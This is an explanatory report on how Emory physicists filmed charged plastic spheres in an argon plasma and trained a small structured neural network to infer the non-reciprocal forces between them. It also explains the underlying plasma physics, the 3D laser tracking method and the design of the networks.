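# How Emory physicists used a neural network to measure the forces between particles in a dusty plasma

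## Dusty plasma and what was believed about its forces

A dusty plasma is an ionised gas that also contains small charged solid particles. In July 2025, four physicists at Emory University in Atlanta (Wentao Yu, Eslam Abdelaleem, Ilya Nemenman and Justin Burton) published *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* in the journal PNAS. The paper reports measurements of the forces on individual particles in such a plasma. The team filmed 9 to 18 plastic spheres floating in ionised argon and trained a small neural network to reproduce each sphere's horizontal acceleration from the forces on it. A neural network is a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers a computer tunes until the function fits the data. The fit accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the measured acceleration. The team used the trained network to determine how strongly the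 spheres push on one another, and found that the two forces in a pair can be unequal. They also worked out the charges on the spheres and the range of the force, and neither followed the rules that physicists commonly assume.

### What a dusty plasma is and where it occurs

In a plasma, some or all of the atoms of a gas have lost an electron, so free electrons and positive ions move separately. Dust in a plasma collects electrons and ions and becomes charged, so it responds to electric fields and pushes on other dust. Merlino (2021), in *Dusty plasmas*, gives the grain size as about 10 nanometres to 10 micrometres (a micrometre, µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre). The Emory spheres, with labelled diameters of 8.00, 9.46 and 12.8 µm, lie at the top of that range or just beyond it.

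Dusty plasmas, also known as complex plasmas, occur in planetary rings, comet tails and interstellar clouds, above the surface of the Moon, and in fusion devices. In 1924 Irving Langmuir described what was probably the first laboratory example, an electric arc in which tiny droplets of tungsten had picked up electrons and were drifting in the arc's electric field (Merlino and Goree, 2004, *Dusty Plasmas in the Laboratory, Industry, and Space*). Interest grew quickly only in the 1980s. The Voyager 2 spacecraft photographed spokes in Saturn's B ring that formed in as little as five minutes, too fast to be explained by gravity alone. In 1989 Gary Selwyn of IBM shone a laser into a reactor for making computer chips and found clouds of dust hanging above the silicon wafers. The dust was a nuisance to chip makers because it fell on the wafers when the power went off, but plasma physicists learned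 from the discovery how to keep dust suspended in a laboratory. The Emory chamber still uses 13.56 MHz, the same radio frequency as typical chip reactors.

Merlino reserves the term "dusty plasma" for a plasma with enough dust to change the plasma itself, for example by absorbing many of the free electrons. A cloud of 9 to 18 spheres is a borderline case by that standard, but physicists still call such clouds dusty plasmas.

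Dusty plasmas are appealing partly because a camera can follow every grain, whereas nobody can film the ions of an ordinary plasma one by one. A silica grain 1 µm across has about a trillion times the mass of a proton, so it moves slowly, and it scatters enough laser light to show up as a dot. But *DustNET*, a review by Wang, Burton, Nemenman and colleagues (2026), states that no fully predictive model exists for either laboratory or natural dusty plasmas.

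### How a particle becomes charged and stays up

Electrons strike an uncharged grain far more often than ions do, because they move much faster. In the Emory plasma, the electrons had a temperature of 1 to 2 electronvolts, roughly 10,000 to 20,000 kelvin, while the ions were at 0.04 electronvolts, not far above room temperature. An argon ion also has about 73,000 times the mass of an electron. If the electrons are at 1.5 electronvolts, a typical electron moves about 1,600 times as fast as a typical ion (calculated here, not in the paper).

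The grain therefore becomes negative. Its growing charge repels all but the fastest electrons and attracts more ions, so the electron current falls and the ion current rises. When the two currents match, the charge stops growing. For the Emory spheres, this happens at around 10,000 times the charge of an electron. The balance depends on the temperature and density of the surrounding electrons and ions, so a grain that moves to a part of the plasma where these differ will gain or lose charge until the currents match again.

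The same process charges any surface in contact with the plasma. The metal electrode at the bottom of the Emory chamber settled at a voltage of −5 to −15 volts. Just above it lies the sheath, a thin layer with a strong electric field, which drives positive ions down and negative particles up. A particle floats where the electric force on it equals its weight:

qE = mg

Here q is the size of the particle's charge, E the field strength, m the particle's mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. A sphere 12.8 µm across has a mass of about 1.65 nanograms. If it carries 10,000 elementary charges, it needs a field of roughly 10 volts per millimetre to balance its weight. This estimate is not from the paper.

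Over most of the sheath, the upward electric force grows towards the electrode, so a sphere that sinks a little gets a stronger push up, and one that rises gets a weaker push and falls back. Douglass, Land and colleagues (2011), in *Determination of the levitation limits of dust particles within the sheath*, reconstructed this force from films of falling particles and found that it peaks near the electrode. No particle can float stably below that peak. The Emory spheres hovered about 4.2 mm above the electrode. The vertical forces on them were about a hundred times as strong as the others, so the cloud was flat, about 10 mm across and 1 mm thick.

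### The screened Coulomb force

Two negatively charged particles repel each other. In empty space the force would follow Coulomb's law and fall with the square of the distance. In a plasma, each negative particle attracts ions and pushes electrons away, and the resulting cloud of extra positive charge partly cancels the particle's own charge when measured from a distance. The usual formula for the repulsion is the screened Coulomb force:

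F = (q₁q₂ / 4πε₀ρ) × (1/ρ + 1/λ) × exp(−ρ/λ)

F is the force on either particle, q₁ and q₂ are their charges, and ρ is the distance between them, which is their horizontal separation if they are at the same height. The constant ε₀, the permittivity of free space, sets the strength of electric forces, and the screening length λ sets how quickly the force weakens with distance. The formula follows from an interaction energy of q₁q₂ exp(−ρ/λ) / 4πε₀ρ. The force is the rate at which this energy falls with distance, and the 1/ρ and the exponential each contribute one of the terms in the bracket.

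When the particles are much closer together than λ, the exponential is nearly 1 and the 1/ρ in the bracket dominates, so the force approximately follows Coulomb's law. Screening weakens the force at larger distances, to 74% of its unscreened value at one screening length, 20% at three and 4% at five.

Exchanging q₁ and q₂ doesn't change the formula, so it always gives equal and opposite forces, as Newton's third law requires. According to *Wake-mediated propulsion of an upstream particle in two-dimensional plasma crystals* (Laut, 2017), the formula describes the interaction well in the bulk of a plasma, far from the electrodes. In experiments on Earth, however, the particles float in the sheath, near an electrode.

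### The ion wake and Newton's third law

Ions in the sheath move quickly past a particle. In the classical theory of the sheath, which Douglass and colleagues summarise, ions must enter it at a speed of at least √(kTₑ/mᵢ), where k is Boltzmann's constant, Tₑ the electron temperature and mᵢ the ion mass. For argon with electrons at 1.5 electronvolts, this minimum is about 1.9 km/s. Yu and colleagues put the speed of the ions passing their spheres at more than 2 km/s.

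A negative particle in this downward stream bends the paths of the ions towards itself, so they converge underneath it and form an ion wake, a region of extra positive charge. *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma*, Emory University's account of the study, compares this with the wake of a boat, which can push or pull a second boat depending on where that boat is.

Suppose two particles float at different heights, one a little to the side of the other. The upper particle's wake is close to the lower particle and attracts it, which offsets part of the repulsion. The lower particle's wake is further down still, a long way from the upper particle, and has little effect on it. A simplified calculation with made-up numbers gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let the upper particle be 0.3 mm higher than the lower one and 0.4 mm to the side. Treat each wake as a positive point charge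 at a fixed distance below its particle, a common simplification that Laut describes, and let that charge be 30% of the particle's own and 0.3 mm below it. Without screening, the horizontal forces in arbitrary units are:

| Force on | Repulsion by the other particle | Attraction by the other particle's wake | Net push away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper particle | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Lower particle | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

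The two particles still repel each other, but the push on the upper one is more than twice the push on the lower one. With a stronger wake, the lower particle would move towards the upper one while the upper one moved away. Forces that are not equal and opposite are called non-reciprocal. If the two identical particles float at the same height, each wake is equally far from the other particle, so the horizontal forces match again.

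Unequal forces between two particles are consistent with Newton's third law once the ions are included. Considered alone, the pair has a net sideways force on it and would speed up with nothing pushing it from outside. But the ions exchange momentum with the particles as they swerve past, and they carry the momentum missing from the pair towards the electrode. Ivlev, Bartnick and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical mechanics for non-reciprocal forces*, state the general rule that the third law holds for the particles and their environment taken together, but can fail for the particles alone when the environment moves past them.

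*Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026), a review of the subject, points out that a fluctuating medium between two particles can produce unequal average forces only if something drives the medium out of equilibrium. In the sheath, the power supply does this by maintaining the field that accelerates the ions. The particles can draw both energy and momentum from the ion flow. In *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (2026), Shu, Li and colleagues used nearly the same apparatus in Burton's laboratory and saw orderly clusters of a few spheres occasionally break up into a gas-like swarm, with no change in the settings. In their simulations, non-reciprocal forces produced these bursts, while random noise alone only heated the particles.

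Physicists had measured these forces in pairs of particles before the Emory study. In *Non-perturbative experiments on plasma-mediated particle interaction and the ion wake potential* (2018), the upper particle's force on the lower one changed about 2.4 times as steeply with vertical distance as the lower particle's force on the upper one. *Ion-wake Field inside a Glass Box* (2016) gives a ratio between the two interactions ranging from roughly 5 to 60 for vertical distances above 0.7 mm. These results established the effect but did not provide a law for the force at any given separation and pair of heights, which the Emory team set out to find.

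### Two assumptions about charge and range

To infer a particle's properties from a measured force, physicists need to know how the particle's charge and the screening length behave, and they had a standard answer for both.

For the charge, it came from orbital-motion-limited (OML) theory, which goes back to work by Harold Mott-Smith and Langmuir in the 1920s. The theory uses the conservation of energy and angular momentum to decide which of the electrons and ions approaching a particle will hit it. Tang and Delzanno (2015), in *Orbital-motion-limited theory of dust charging and plasma response*, call it the most widely used theory of dust charging. For a particle of radius r at a voltage V relative to the plasma, with ions that have each lost one electron, the currents are:

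electron current = −4πr² e n √(kTₑ/2πmₑ) × exp(eV/kTₑ)

ion current = 4πr² e n √(kTᵢ/2πmᵢ) × (1 − eV/kTᵢ)

Here e is the elementary charge, n is the density of electrons and of ions, and T and m are their temperatures and masses, with the subscript e for electrons and i for ions. Each current is the particle's surface area, 4πr², times a rate that depends only on the plasma and V. When the two currents cancel, the area drops out of the equation, so particles of every size in the same plasma settle at the same voltage. For argon at the Emory temperatures, again taking 1.5 electronvolts for the electrons, the equation gives about −4 volts.

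A further step leads from voltage to charge. It treats the particle as a spherical capacitor, whose charge is proportional to its voltage and its diameter d:

q = 2πε₀dV

(The preprint by Yu and colleagues prints this relation with q and V exchanged.) At −4 volts it gives about 18,000 elementary charges for the largest Emory spheres and 11,500 for the smallest; these figures, like the voltage, are not in the paper. Since V is the same for all sizes, charge grows in proportion to diameter. The mass of a sphere grows as the cube of the diameter, so the diameter grows as the cube root of the mass, and

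q ∝ m^(1/3)

A particle's charge should be proportional to the cube root of its mass, so a particle with eight times the mass should carry twice the charge. Yu and colleagues write the power in this relation, the charge exponent, as p, and they later compared it with experiment.

OML theory assumes that electrons and ions reach the particle without colliding with gas atoms, and that the particle is small compared with the screening length. The size condition matters little here, since the corrections that Tang and Delzanno discuss would raise the charge on the largest Emory spheres by only about 0.5% to 3%. The ion stream does not by itself invalidate the prediction either. Douglass and colleagues give a modified ion current for the sheath that is also proportional to r², so the size still cancels for particles at the same height. Merlino and Goree wrote in 2004 that several experimental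 methods had verified that charge grows linearly with diameter.

The other assumption concerned the screening length, which physicists took to be a property of the plasma alone. The reason is the standard formula for it, the Debye length:

λ = √(ε₀kT/ne²)

The formula for the screening length λ contains the temperature and density of the electrons or the ions, along with constants of nature, but no properties of the dust particle. *Comparison of dust charging between Orbital-Motion-Limited theory and Particle-In-Cell simulations* (2016) gives it in this form for both species. With a density of 4 × 10¹³ per cubic metre, the middle of the Emory range, the formula gives about 1.4 mm for the electrons and 0.24 mm for the ions. In a plasma at rest, the cold ions do most of the screening, so the shorter length applies. In the sheath, the ions move too fast to screen well, and Yu and colleagues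 would expect, to a first approximation, the electron value, which is 1 to 2 mm in their experiments. In either case, a large sphere and a small one at the same place should have the same λ.

This second assumption is less justified in the sheath than in the bulk because the formula describes a symmetrical cloud around each particle, and the ion wake is not symmetrical. Physicists kept using the screened Coulomb force there because it is simple and fits reasonably well for particles at the same height.

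### Why the forces were hard to measure

Physicists can use the particles themselves as probes in the sheath and infer the forces from their motion. Measuring the surrounding plasma and calculating the forces from it would be more direct, but Douglass and colleagues explain that this fails in the sheath because a separate probe alters the plasma and there is no complete theory of the sheath.

Most earlier work of this kind relied on particles almost at rest. Researchers recorded the small random motions of a pair, or the vibrations of a crystal of many particles, and deduced how stiffly the particles were coupled. This stiffness is the slope of the force at one separation. A highly charged pair with a short screening length can have the same slope there as a weakly charged pair with a long one. Telling them apart requires measuring the force over a range of distances, which particles almost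 at rest do not cover.

Another difficulty is that particles of different sizes float at different heights. Weight grows with the cube of the diameter, but charge, on the OML assumption, grows only in proportion to the diameter, so the field needed to hold a particle up grows with the square. A 12.8 µm sphere needs about 2.6 times the field that an 8.00 µm sphere needs (again an estimate that is not in the paper), so it floats lower in the sheath, where the field is stronger. Douglass and colleagues saw the same ordering in their chamber, where particles of 8.89 and 11.93 µm floated below those of 6.37 µm.

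Both a particle's charge and the screening length change steeply with depth in the plasma. If a large particle at rest has more charge than theory predicts, the cause may be its size or its position, and the measurement alone does not show which. Yu and colleagues call this the main obstacle to finding out how charge and screening length depend on particle size. To overcome it, an experimenter needs to film large and small particles as they pass through the same height, and as they come close together and move far apart.

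## Making the particles move and tracking them in three dimensions

Three years before the PNAS paper, *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* (Yu, Cho and Burton, 2022) reported experiments on one or two spheres that were almost at rest. The experiments gave a charge and a screening length, but with large errors and at only one separation. In the later experiments, the physicists used more spheres, kept them moving and tracked each one in three dimensions.

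### What nearly resting particles could reveal

A single sphere above the electrode wandered by about 50 µm, roughly one camera pixel, as gas atoms struck it at random. Over so short a distance, the sideways force that holds a sphere near the centre grows in proportion to the displacement, like the force of a spring. Yu, Cho and Burton described the motion with six numbers, including the spring's stiffness and the drag from the gas. To extract these numbers from noisy tracks, they simulated 400,000 tracks with known values, reduced each track to 132 statistics, and trained two machine-learning models to recover the values. On simulated tracks, the models were about 1.5 times as accurate as the usual fit to the frequency spectrum. To test the models on real spheres, the team pulled one aside with a magnet outside the chamber, removed the magnet, and fitted the sphere's motion as it settled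 back. The fit agreed with the models' estimates within the error bars.

Two spheres settle at a separation r₀, where their repulsion balances the spring. The stiffness of the spring therefore gives the strength of the repulsion at r₀, and the vibrations of the pair give how steeply the repulsion changes with distance there. If the screened Coulomb formula holds, these two measurements determine the charge and screening length. The screening length was 1 to 2 mm. The charges agreed well with a version of OML theory that allows for the ion stream, which predicted 16,600 to 19,200 elementary charges for a 9.46 µm sphere and 22,500 to 26,000 for a 12.8 µm sphere.

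With this method, small measurement errors cause large errors in the screening length. An unscreened repulsion falls by 2% when the separation grows by 1%, and screening makes the fall slightly steeper. The method calculates the screening length from that small excess. A fall of 2.2% gives a screening length of 1.8 times r₀, while a fall of 2.1% gives 2.7 times r₀ (calculated here from the screened Coulomb formula). An error of about 5% in the steepness therefore changes the screening length by half. In the 2022 study, Yu and colleagues estimated that the errors in charge and screening length were up to ten times the error in the frequencies used to calculate them.

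The method also gave one average charge for the pair, even if the two spheres differed slightly. Because larger spheres float lower, the team measured the two sizes at different heights, so the agreement with OML theory does not show how charge depends on size at a fixed height. The models needed simulated tracks for training because random kicks dominated the motion. The paper suggests that in a system of many vigorously moving particles, the forces would outweigh the noise and researchers might be able to infer them from experimental data alone.

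### The chamber and the spheres

For the experiments in the PNAS paper, the team filled a vacuum chamber with argon at 0.5 to 1.5 pascals, around a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. A radio-frequency supply drove the electrode, an aluminium disc 15 cm across, at 13.56 MHz with 2 to 7 watts, enough to ionise a small fraction of the gas. The team shook the spheres from a reservoir into the plasma, where they floated about 4.2 mm above the electrode. Yu's doctoral thesis, *Inferring force laws from many-body systems in dusty plasma by machine learning* (2024), describes a similar set-up in which an aluminium ring 3.7 mm high, placed on the edge of the electrode, kept the spheres from drifting sideways.

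The spheres are made of melamine-formaldehyde, a hard plastic. The three labelled diameters of 12.8, 9.46 and 8.00 µm correspond to masses of 1.65, 0.66 and 0.40 nanograms. The team deliberately mixed sizes. The 12.8 µm spheres vary in diameter by only about 2.5%, so under OML theory their charges would also vary by 2.5%, too little to establish how charge depends on size. From the smallest size to the largest, mass increases by a factor of four and the charge predicted by OML theory by a factor of 1.6 (these comparisons are not in the paper).

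A mixture is harder to analyse, because the same push accelerates a light sphere more than a heavy one. The analysis therefore has to treat each sphere separately, and the network uses their average heights to distinguish them.

### Stirring the ions with a magnet

Gas drag slows a 12.8 µm sphere at a rate of 0.95 per second at a gas pressure of 1 pascal, according to the formula in the 2022 study. With no other forces acting on it, the sphere would lose about 60% of its speed every second. The spheres settle into fixed positions unless something keeps supplying energy.

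The team placed a cylindrical neodymium magnet, 7.5 cm across, inside the electrode, which produced an uneven field of about 0.04 tesla at the height of the spheres. The field deflects ions that have some sideways velocity as they stream towards the electrode, creating a swirling flow that drags the spheres round with it. The spheres are much heavier than the ions, so the field's direct effect on them is negligible. With 10,000 elementary charges, a 12.8 µm sphere would take about 45 hours to complete a circle in this field (an estimate made here). Yu and Burton (2023), in *3D tracking of particles in a dusty plasma by laser sheet tomography*, used the same kind of magnet at 1.0 pascal, with a field of about 0.05 tesla, and their spheres circled about once every half second.

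Spheres can also move without a magnet if the pressure is low enough. At 0.1 pascals, Yu and Burton saw them bob up and down by about 1 mm. One explanation in Yu's thesis is that a sphere's charge takes a moment to adjust as its height changes, so the electric force lags behind the motion and adds a little energy in each cycle. The magnet keeps the spheres moving at ten times that pressure.

### Why about nine spheres are needed

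With fewer than about nine spheres, the swirling ions tended to produce a rotating crystal, in which the whole pattern turns like a rigid plate. Each pair then stays at a fixed separation, so the recording contains information about the force at that separation only, as in the 2022 study. Each sphere also feels a constant inward force from its surroundings and a constant outward push from its neighbours, and the physicists can determine only the sum of the two from its motion. When the spheres change places, the same sphere passes through one spot with its neighbours near and then far away, which lets the physicists separate the two forces.

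Nine is not a sharp limit. The team filmed one rotating crystal with six spheres and another with nine, but one of the experiments used for the force measurements also had nine.

Yu and colleagues analysed five experiments. The spread in this table is the standard deviation of a sphere's position, averaged over all the spheres in the experiment:

| Number of spheres | Gas pressure (Pa) | Vertical spread (mm) | Horizontal spread (mm) |
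|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.060 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.082 | 1.14 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 2.24 |
| 18 | 1.20 | 0.033 | 1.38 |

The horizontal spread is roughly one or two millimetres, about 20 to 40 times the range over which a single sphere moved in the 2022 study. This gives the network a wide range of separations to train on. It also has many pairs to train on, since 15 spheres form 105 pairs and 18 form 153.

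The spheres moved much less vertically than horizontally. In the 15-sphere experiment, the lightest spheres floated on average about 0.4 mm above the heaviest, more than three times the typical vertical spread of one sphere. A light and a heavy sphere therefore reached the same height only when both were far from their average heights. The experiment was meant to allow comparisons between sizes at equal height, and those comparisons depend on these less common moments.

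A trend with pressure across the five experiments could partly reflect other differences between them. Three were run at 1.00 pascal, and the other two differ from those three in the number of spheres as well as in pressure. The mix of sizes also varied. The 15-sphere experiment included five spheres of 8.00 µm, and the 18-sphere experiment included five of 9.46 µm.

### From a moving sheet of light to positions

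Burton's laboratory had previously lit its particles with a fixed horizontal sheet of laser light, about 0.13 mm thick, and filmed them from above. Yu explains in the thesis that this setup didn't record vertical motion, and that fast particles were harder to track, so the average energy came out too low. Other groups use several cameras at different angles. That works for dense clouds, but it requires calibrating the cameras against one another and matching each particle between views, and Yu and Burton report that individual particles had been tracked this way for only 30 to 50 frames. They instead kept a single camera and moved the laser sheet, a method known as laser sheet tomography. Earlier versions in dusty plasmas had reached at most 15 sweeps a second.

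For the PNAS experiments, the procedure was as follows:

1. A laser beam strikes a small motor-driven mirror half a metre from the spheres, and a lens spreads the beam into a flat horizontal sheet. The mirror tilts back and forth so that the sheet sweeps through about 4 mm of height, 200 times a second.
2. A camera above the chamber takes 8,000 frames a second, or about 40 during each sweep. Successive frames are therefore slices about 0.1 mm apart in height.
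3. A sphere appears as a bright spot only when the sheet passes over it. Because the sheet is thicker than the spacing of the slices, the sphere shows up in several neighbouring frames.
4. A program called Trackpy finds the centre of each spot, weighting the pixels by brightness. The centre within the frame gives the horizontal position, and the same averaging across neighbouring frames gives the height.
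5. The program links the positions from one sweep to the next into a track for each sphere.

The tracking gives a three-dimensional position for every sphere 200 times a second. The 15-sphere recording lasted 49.4 seconds and yielded almost 150,000 positions. The spheres bobbed vertically about 25 times a second, so the camera recorded each sphere about eight times per oscillation. That is enough to follow its height but too coarse to work out vertical forces, and the team inferred only the horizontal ones.

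To convert a frame number into a height, Yu and Burton stood a paper triangle where the spheres would float. The sheet made a bright line across the triangle, and since the triangle's angles were known, the length of the line gave the height. A paper rectangle 4 mm behind the triangle provided a fixed length for scale. The sheet rose at a steady rate except near the start and end of each sweep, so in their demonstration they discarded the first two and last two of the 20 frames in each sweep.

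The PNAS paper gives the resolution as 50 µm in the horizontal plane and 100 µm in height. These figures match the width of a pixel and the spacing of the slices, but averaging over a spot locates its centre more precisely. In the 2022 study, with slices 200 µm apart, the team estimated errors of about 4 µm in the plane and 16 µm in height. They confirmed the accuracy by filming artificial dots that moved along known paths on a screen. Part of the remaining error comes from pixel-locking, a bias in which the calculated centre of a spot only about two pixels wide falls too often near a whole-pixel position. The tracking code corrects this statistically.

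### Correcting the geometry

The raw positions x′, y′ and z′ contain two small distortions. The sheet fans out from the mirror, so it is slightly tilted for most of the sweep, and spheres that appear in the same frame can be at different heights. The other distortion is parallax. A sphere closer to the camera appears further from the centre of the image, just as a nearby object looks larger. Yu and Burton corrected both with simple geometry:

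z = z′ (y₀ + y′) / y₀

y = y′ (z₀ − z) / z₀

x = x′ (z₀ − z) / z₀

Here y is the horizontal distance from the centre of the cloud, measured away from the mirror, and z is the height relative to the centre. The mirror is y₀ = 500 mm from the centre, and the camera is z₀ = 525 mm above the centre.

The corrections are typically a few micrometres, but the analysis depends on acceleration, which magnifies errors that change quickly. For example, if a sphere circles the centre twice a second while bobbing 25 times a second with an amplitude of 0.1 mm, parallax shifts its apparent horizontal position by at most 0.02%. For movements of the same size, acceleration grows with the square of the frequency, so this shift adds a false acceleration of about 3% of the real one (calculated here, before any smoothing of the data).

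Parallax leaves a recognisable trace. In one of Yu and Burton's recordings, a sphere moved horizontally at 0.6 Hz and vertically at 3.9 Hz. To first order, the apparent position is

y′ = y + yz / z₀

The extra term multiplies two oscillations. A product of two cosines equals the sum of two others, one at the difference of the original frequencies and one at their sum. The horizontal motion should therefore contain false peaks at 3.3 and 4.5 Hz. Yu and Burton found peaks at both frequencies, and the peaks disappeared after the correction.

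The sweep causes a timing error because the sheet reaches spheres at different heights at different moments. If two spheres are 1 mm apart in height, the sheet reaches them about 1.25 milliseconds apart. In that time, a sphere that circles the centre every half second at a radius of 3 mm moves almost 50 µm, or about one pixel (this report's estimate). Yu and Burton removed this error by interpolating every track to the middle of each sweep.

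### Keeping the identities straight

Trackpy locates the spots in each frame, then groups the spots that appear to belong to the same sphere. Yu and Burton warn that it may confuse two spheres that come within two voxels of each other. A voxel is a box one pixel wide and one slice high. Thinner slices reduce the risk because a sphere passing over another is more likely to be in a clearly separate slice.

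Suppose the program swaps a light sphere and a heavy one halfway through a recording. At the moment of the swap, each track jumps. If the spheres were 0.1 mm apart, the jump looks like an acceleration of about 4 metres per second squared, roughly eight times that of a sphere circling 3 mm from the centre every half second. A single false jump does limited harm, but the damage continues afterwards. Each track now combines half the motion of a light sphere with half that of a heavy one. In the 15-sphere experiment, the average heights of such a pair would change from about 0.23 and −0.16 mm to nearly the same value, 0.04 mm for both. The network would take the two spheres for equals, although the same force accelerates one of them four times as much as the other. It would then learn wrong forces for both, and the masses and charges calculated from those forces would be wrong too. (The numbers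 in this example are not from the paper.)

The forces between spheres are strongest during close encounters, so discarding these moments to avoid mix-ups would lose valuable data. For the PNAS experiments, Yu and colleagues took special care to distinguish spheres that were very close together, and they warn that mistaken identities can have a "detrimental effect" on the model. Yu and Burton reported more than 10,000 consecutive frames without a mix-up in each of their two demonstrations. They also suggested using a sphere's average brightness, energy and height to recognise it after an encounter. Height can also help check finished tracks, because a swap between unequal spheres would make one track settle abruptly at a lower level and the other at a higher one. The trajectories from all five experiments are public on GitHub, so other researchers can look for such shifts.

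## Choosing the structure of the neural network

The team used a neural network to infer the forces that caused the accelerations in the particles' tracks. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. With enough units, the network can approximate almost any smooth relationship.

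A network flexible enough to represent any relationship among 15 moving spheres would need far more data than one recording contains, and it would not show which sphere was pushing on which. The physicists therefore had to decide what to fix in advance and what to let the network learn. According to Emory University, they discussed this at weekly meetings for more than a year, and Nemenman describes the structure they chose as "fairly simple". *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, an abstract for a plasma physics meeting in autumn 2023, describes it as a model into which researchers can build the physics "step by step".

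### The equation of motion

Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, the preprint of the PNAS paper, start from Newton's second law in the horizontal plane. For sphere i:

aᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ ρ̂ᵢⱼ + fᵢᵉⁿᵛ − γᵢvᵢ

On the left is the sphere's horizontal acceleration. The sum runs over all the other spheres j. Each of its terms has a strength fᵢⱼ and a direction ρ̂ᵢⱼ, an arrow of length one that points horizontally from sphere j to sphere i, so a positive fᵢⱼ is a repulsion and a negative one an attraction. The environmental force fᵢᵉⁿᵛ comes from the surroundings, mainly the sideways electric field that keeps the cloud together and the swirling ions that carry it round. The last term is gas drag, with drag coefficient γᵢ and velocity vᵢ. (Emory University's account gives gravity as an example of an environmental force, but gravity pulls straight down and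 does not appear in this horizontal equation.)

All the terms are reduced forces, meaning forces divided by the mass of the sphere they act on, because a film shows accelerations and nobody had weighed the individual spheres. If two spheres have different masses, f₁₂ and f₂₁ differ in size even when the forces are equal and opposite.

In the 15-sphere experiment, the acceleration of each sphere is the sum of 14 pair forces, an environmental force and drag. The spheres' tracks give only this total, and how training can divide it among the terms depends on the network's structure.

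### Three small networks

Each kind of term has its own network. The size identifier in this table is a sphere's average height over the recording, which takes the place of its unknown mass:

| Network | Inputs | Layers between input and output | Output | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair force | Horizontal separation, both heights, both size identifiers | 3 layers of 32 units | Reduced force × separation | 2,337 |
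| Environment | The sphere's x, y, height and size identifier | 3 layers of 16 units | Reduced force in x and in y | 658 |
| Drag | The sphere's size identifier | 2 layers of 16 units | Drag coefficient | 321 |

The last column is this report's own count, based on the layer sizes in the preprint. Each unit has one adjustable weight for every number it receives, plus an adjustable constant. The first layer of the pair network has 32 × (5 + 1) = 192 adjustable numbers, the next two have 32 × (32 + 1) = 1,056 each, and the output has 33. The three networks have 3,316 in total.

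The 49.4-second recording of 15 spheres contains 9,880 time points. With two components of acceleration for each sphere, that makes almost 300,000 values, or about 90 for each adjustable number. This overstates the amount of information, because the team averages the motion over 0.08-second windows to suppress noise, and neighbouring windows share most of their data. Counting only windows that do not overlap leaves about 18,500 values, or between five and six for each adjustable number (also calculated here). That is enough for a small network with the right structure, but not for one many times larger.

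Training adjusts all three networks together, because only the sum of their outputs can be compared with a measurement. Yu and colleagues report that training typically takes two to three hours on a desktop computer. They add a penalty for large weights in the pair and environment networks, which favours smooth force curves.

The pair network outputs the force multiplied by the separation because a small network can fit this product more easily than the force itself, which rises more steeply as two spheres approach. When the separation shrinks from 1.2 to 0.3 mm, an unscreened repulsion grows 16-fold, but its product with the separation grows only fourfold. Multiplying by the separation also avoids calculating a square root for every pair at every moment.

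### What the pair network can represent

The equation is based on the assumption that each neighbour exerts a separate force, so the push of one sphere on another does not depend on where the other 13 are. One small function can therefore be trained on all 210 combinations of a pushing and a pushed sphere, and the same design works for clouds of 9 or 18 spheres. Without this assumption, the network would need all 45 coordinates of the 15 spheres as inputs, and the recording would provide only 9,880 examples of their arrangement.

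Under this assumption, a third sphere cannot affect the force between two others, though in a plasma it could. *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (Howe, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a particle's position relative to its neighbours affected its charge and the shape of its ion wake. If sphere B drifts into the wake of sphere A and collects some of the extra ions there, B becomes less negative and pushes less strongly on sphere C. The force between B and C then depends on A.

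*Inferring force law in many-particle systems using physics-tailored machine learning*, an abstract by Yu, Burton and colleagues for the American Physical Society's March Meeting in 2023, reported that the model accounted for 99% of the variance in acceleration but "fails in certain regimes where N-body interactions govern the force between particles". In an N-body interaction, the force depends on more than two particles at once. The abstract does not identify the regimes. A year later, *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, an abstract by Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues with the same title as the preprint, did not mention the failure. The preprint describes forces between dust particles as pairwise "to leading order", which leaves room for smaller effects that are not pairwise.

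In the five experiments used for the force measurements, the model's good overall fit limits how large such effects could have been. They could still have occurred in tight groups of three or more spheres, which may be too rare to lower the overall score much. One way to look for them would be to check whether the model's errors grow when several spheres crowd together.

The pair force must also point along the horizontal line between the two spheres. If a sphere's wake lies directly below it, the two appear at the same point from above, so their combined horizontal force on a neighbour can only point towards or away from that point. The network therefore needs one output for each pair instead of two. It cannot represent a force at right angles to the line, which a tilted wake would produce. The magnet gives the ions some sideways motion, so a slight tilt is conceivable (this example is not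 from the paper). Training would then attribute as much of the resulting force as possible to the environment, and the rest would remain as error.

The network uses three numbers for the position of a pair: the horizontal separation and the two heights. Moving both spheres 2 mm to the left, or rotating the pair about a vertical axis, leaves these numbers unchanged, so encounters anywhere in the cloud help to determine the same force curve. If each position input is divided into ten steps, three inputs make 1,000 combinations, and the 9,880 moments in the recording supply an average of about ten examples of each for any given pair. With all six coordinates of the two spheres, there would be a million combinations, and only about one in a hundred would have an example. These figures are a rough illustration, since the spheres visit some places much more often than others. The three inputs also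 prevent the network from detecting a change in the pair force between the centre of the cloud and its edge. If the plasma were denser in the middle, the result would be an average over the cloud.

The same simplification would be wrong for height. A sphere's charge depends on how deep it is in the sheath, so the force between two spheres changes if both move down together, even though the distance between them stays the same. The network therefore takes both heights as inputs, not just their difference.

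The network's structure does not enforce Newton's third law. To find the force on sphere 1, the computer enters the height and size identifier of sphere 1 first and those of sphere 2 second. To find the force on sphere 2, it swaps them. The two results need not match, so the network can represent non-reciprocal forces. However, if the spheres have the same size identifier and height, swapping their inputs changes nothing, and the forces are automatically equal. Agreement between the forces on two nearly identical spheres at the same height is therefore weak evidence that training found the right forces. Two spheres of different sizes provide a stronger test, because the network could give them any pair of values.

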